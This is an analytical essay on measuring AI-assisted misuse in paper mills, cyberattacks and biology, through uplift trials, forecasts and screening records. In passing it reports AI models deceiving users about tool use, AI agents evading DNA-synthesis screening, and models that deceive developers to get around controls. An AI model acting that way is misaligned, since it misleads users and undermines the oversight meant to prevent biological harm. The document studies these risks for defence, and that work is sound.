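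The contents of the matched conversations would be more informative than the number of matches. They could show whether the model invented the results or only corrected the English, which no detector of model-typical wording can do. They might also show whether a paper mill had a finished manuscript before it used the chatbot. For cyberattacks, a similar comparison with investigators' records could show which model-assisted attempts succeeded, and therefore how many break-ins involved the accounts that providers close.

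The loss of privacy would be serious. Researchers put unpublished findings into chatbots, and some may include details about patients. The 150 matches among ordinary papers would mostly belong to honest authors, yet a publisher that learned their names could punish them for not declaring that they used a chatbot. The comparison must include these authors, because a 60% match rate among mill papers means little without the rate among ordinary ones. Providers would also have to keep conversations for the months or years between drafting and publication, and a larger archive is more tempting to thieves. Linking cyberattack records to conversations would expose victims' weaknesses as well as users' prompts.

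A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could reduce the exposure. Each side converts short, overlapping passages into codes, and the technique compares the codes without revealing the text behind those that don't match. The two sides can arrange to learn only how many papers matched. But that count doesn't show whether a model fabricated a paper's experiment or fixed the paper's grammar, which is the main thing researchers would want to learn from the conversations.

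An independent body could combine the two approaches by reading conversations only for papers that other evidence had already shown to be fraudulent, and receiving only totals for ordinary papers. Strangers would still read the conversations of some innocent authors whose papers were put in the first group by mistake, so a detector's flag would be far too weak a reason to put a paper there.

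## Biological misuse: measuring uplift when there are almost no cases

Cyberattacks are hard to count, but there are many of them. Deliberate biological attacks are so rare that even a complete list would provide little evidence about whether language models had made them more common.

### What quiet years can show

Suppose biological attacks occur independently at an average rate of one a decade, and language models then double the rate to two. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing none:

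*chance of no attacks = e^−(attacks per year × years)*

If attacks happen on average once a decade, the chance of five years without one is e^−0.5, or 61%. If the rate doubles, the chance falls to e^−1, or 37%. Five years without an attack are therefore only about 1.6 times as likely at the original rate as at the doubled rate. An analyst who initially thought the two rates equally likely should then be 62% confident that the rate had not doubled. Raising the odds to 20 to one would take 30 years without an attack.

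A single attack wouldn't show whether the rate had doubled either. The chance of exactly one in five years is 30% at the old rate and 37% at the doubled rate. Five years without an attack wouldn't rule out even a much larger increase, since such a stretch would still occur about 5% of the time at six attacks a decade.

Waiting for more data would also be unacceptable, because a method that needs several attacks to measure uplift can't help prevent those attacks. A journal can retract a fraudulent paper, but nobody can undo an epidemic, and developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

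### Trials with and without a model

Because there are almost no cases to study, researchers give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare what they can do. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage in a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 participants, and a 2024 trial by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model. The models tested are long out of date, and neither trial involved laboratory work.

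Four studies from 2026 go further. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues) had novices work in a real laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Gupta and colleagues had people with a little training write attack plans, and Anthropic had PhD-level biologists write a laboratory protocol.

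| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer-based problems | Over 17% correct with models, about 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 people in the biological part | Written plans, rated by experts | No material uplift |
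| Anthropic | 12 biologists with Claude Mythos Preview, 6 with only the internet | Written protocol, graded for fatal errors | Significantly better protocols with the model, but none complete |

Hong's team ran the only laboratory trial of the four, from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Neither group received training in laboratory technique. The trial used five tasks to represent the skills needed to make a virus, and the main outcome was completing three of them.

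Four people in the model group and five in the internet group succeeded. The ratio of success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models could have cut success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The team had planned for success rates of 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. At a success rate near 5%, a trial would need roughly 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

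Partial progress was more informative. In cell culture, the easiest of the three core tasks, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, a larger share of the model group reached the step. After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). These models probably helped novices a little with such tasks, and a very large effect is unlikely.

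This was surprising given how well models had done on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation.

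The models also often gave incorrect advice, according to an analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes the analysis, which found that models from 2026 were more accurate. If wrong answers held the novices back, the trial's result may already be out of date. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running such trials about every six months, because rigorous studies rarely fit into companies' release schedules.

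Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based problems. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats this, but the figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, or about 3.4-fold. The study was also only partly randomised, because ten of the 57 participants alternated between having a model and not having one in a fixed pattern.

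In one of Zhang's eight sets of tasks, the model group did no better than the internet group, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.58. Participants had received the key scientific paper in advance, which suggests that much of the models' value in the other sets came from finding the right information. This is only a clue, because the test had other problems, including missing instructions and refusals by some models. But it shows how much the measured uplift can depend on what the control group has.

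### When a better plan still fails

Written plans are cheaper to test than laboratory work, but their scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic's graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. Biologists using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for a group using the older Claude Opus 4.6, and the best protocols in the trial still had two. That is a clear improvement, but a protocol with four such errors still fails. Average scores could therefore improve for years with no effect on success, and then a small further improvement could matter a great deal.

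Gupta and colleagues set a demanding threshold for uplift in advance. The model had to improve a score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an earlier plan. It met this threshold for radiological weapons but not for biological ones. A model that helped greatly with only one kind of planning would fail the test, so "no material uplift" doesn't mean no help. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts could only estimate whether they would work.

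The choice of baseline can also hide uplift. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which ten people used a new model, Beam, and ten used an existing one, Kimi K3, to plan how to make a biological weapon. The Kimi group had the higher average score, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and the difference was not significant. Even a much larger trial of this design would measure what Beam adds when Kimi K3 is already available, not the misuse uplift from language models.

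Comparing each model only with the one before it can hide a large total change. If five successive models each raise the chance of success by 10%, no single release looks alarming, but the total increase is 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Anthropic avoids this by measuring biological uplift against the tools available in 2023. That baseline will become harder to reproduce as search engines and scientific software come to include language models.

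### From ability to attacks

These trials have the control group that studies of publishing lack, but publishing data cover real offenders, who choose their own methods and have something to gain. Trial participants are volunteers who work on a substitute task, often with a model that is out of date by the time the results appear. It isn't clear whether these differences make trials overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory. Hong's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, but they could not ask another person for help or study at home.

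A trial also leaves out the decision to attempt an attack:

*attacks = people who try × share who succeed*

Suppose 100 people try in a decade and 1% succeed, which gives one attack. If models make success 1.42 times as likely, there will be 1.42 attacks, so uplift is 0.42 attacks a decade. Using the ends of Hong's interval, uplift could range from −0.26 to 1.62. If models also double the number of people who try, there will be 2.84 attacks. A trial that assigns everyone the same task can't detect those extra attempts.

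For now, the link between ability and attacks depends on expert judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a finding of fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial would come with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. By that estimate, risk need not rise in proportion to ability, but the estimate is a guess from people who had overestimated Hong's novices. Before the results came out, experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% of the model group to finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure.

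### Forecasts checked after release

Forecasts are more useful if someone later compares them with what happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The team took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After release, the team repeated the measurement on real conversations with the new model.

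For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. On the subset where they could be compared with forecasts from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual prompts. Exact rates were harder to predict, and for GPT-5.4 the method did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. In the worst case, the team predicted that the model would pass off calculations as web searches 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

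The study examines how models behave, so its rates don't measure how often users misuse them. Because the method reuses users' messages from old conversations, it would also miss requests from people who had never thought of asking for help with a weapon until a more capable model attracted them. Very rare failures are also easy to miss, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

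Recording a numerical prediction and checking it with an unchanged method would still be valuable for studying misuse. For instance, a company could predict how many biological requests its filters will block in the three months after a release, and publish the prediction alongside the result. A large miss would show that the company had misjudged its users or its filters, before anyone attempted an attack.

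### What to count instead of attacks

Failed and abandoned attempts are more common than attacks, so counting them reveals a change in the rate sooner. If there were 20 such attempts for every attack, investigators would expect about ten attempts in five years at a rate of one attack a decade, and about 20 at two a decade. If the rate had doubled, the chance of seeing ten or fewer would be about 1%. Five years would be long enough to notice a doubling, provided the records captured a steady share of attempts.

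Four kinds of record could supply such a count.

| Record | What it contains | Who sees it | Baseline from before language models | Treatment of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts seen by AI providers | Suspicious prompts, blocked requests, closed accounts | The provider; others see selected cases | None | The provider decides, and outsiders can't check |
| DNA-synthesis orders | The sequence and the customer's details | The supplier, and sometimes the authorities | Yes, at companies that already screened orders | Staff check the sequence and the customer |
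| Near-miss reports | Foiled plots, thefts, failed attempts | Police, regulators, laboratories | Partial historical records | Investigators or courts judge intent |
| Incident reports required by law | Serious incidents involving advanced models | State officials | None | Developers apply the legal definition, and officials can review reports |

AI providers are the first to see many attempts, but attackers are so rare that false alarms would far outnumber real detections. Suppose 10 million conversations about biology include ten with people planning an attack. A filter with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent conversations. Almost all the flags would therefore come from honest biologists, and their number would jump whenever the provider changed the filter. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 with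 stricter biology filters that pass blocked requests to a less capable model.

Filters miss requests too. In Zhang's study, 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of trouble with safeguards, although the models were from 2025 and many questions would have looked like ordinary science. A provider therefore can't treat its blocked requests as a complete record of attempts, even on its own service.

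DNA orders offer a better baseline. Companies that make DNA to order commonly compare each requested sequence with the DNA of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. An industry consortium has had a shared screening protocol since 2009, so some suppliers should have records from well before ChatGPT. If they kept the orders, researchers could run the same version of the screening software on every year's orders, as they could with tortured phrases. Most flagged orders probably come from legitimate researchers, such as vaccine developers, so researchers should count only the orders that remain suspicious after staff have checked them. No single supplier can produce that count for the whole industry.

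Models may also weaken this trace. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents outperformed the typical expert on a test of evading DNA screening. In September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 met every criterion of a similar test for only one of ten pathogens, and Anthropic doubts that the test shows whether the designs would work. If flagged orders fell, analysts would still have to consider whether there were fewer attackers or whether attackers had become better at avoiding the screen.

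A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses for decades, so investigators can study dangerous mistakes without waiting for crashes. For biological misuse, the equivalent would include a plot that police stopped or a theft from a laboratory. Past cases provide some baseline, and Gupta and colleagues set some of their thresholds using the share of known attempts that had led to real attacks. But the number of foiled plots depends on how hard police look, and someone has to judge whether a plot would have worked before calling it a near miss. The contents of each case may be more useful than the count. If investigators recover a suspect's conversations with a chatbot, they can see which of the suspect's problems the chatbot solved.

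Two US states have made some reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours. Officials learn of incidents sooner under a shorter deadline, but more of the reports may be false alarms because developers have less time to investigate.

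These laws will do little to solve the problem of rare events. California's definition mostly covers cases in which someone has already suffered harm, with an exception for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. Foiled plots and blocked requests for help with a weapon would not normally qualify. A year with no reports of biological harm would therefore be about as uninformative as a year with no attacks. To be useful for measuring uplift, the laws would have to require reports of serious attempts, keep the same definition from year to year, and make developers state how many conversations they had screened.

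### Whether safeguards should wait for evidence

One view is that measured misuse should guide safeguards, because safeguards hinder legitimate work. A filter that blocks dangerous biology also blocks some vaccine research, and applying for special access takes time. Written tests can exaggerate the risk, as the gap between o3's scores and the novices' laboratory results shows. Measurement can also show where safeguards are needed. After Gupta's team found uplift for radiological weapons, the developers added safeguards in that area, and the result of a repeat test no longer exceeded the threshold. There is also little point in collecting evidence of low uplift if it can never lead to looser restrictions.

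The opposing view is that a lack of recorded misuse doesn't show that models are safe. Zhang and colleagues argue that developers and governments should either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or introduce much stronger safeguards. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, warn against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills. Anthropic says it can't be fully confident that Claude Mythos 5.1 would significantly help people with basic training to make a known type of weapon, but it already applies the safeguards intended for models that would.

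For biological weapons, the second view is stronger as long as the only evidence of safety is that nothing has happened. Five years without an incident barely change the odds, and the harm from being wrong could be enormous. The first view is right that there should be a test that could end the precautions. Recent trials can provide one if they are large enough and if developers decide beforehand what result would change their minds. For example, a developer willing to relax its filters only if uplift were below 1.5-fold could not do so based on Hong's trial, because the trial's interval extends to 2.6.
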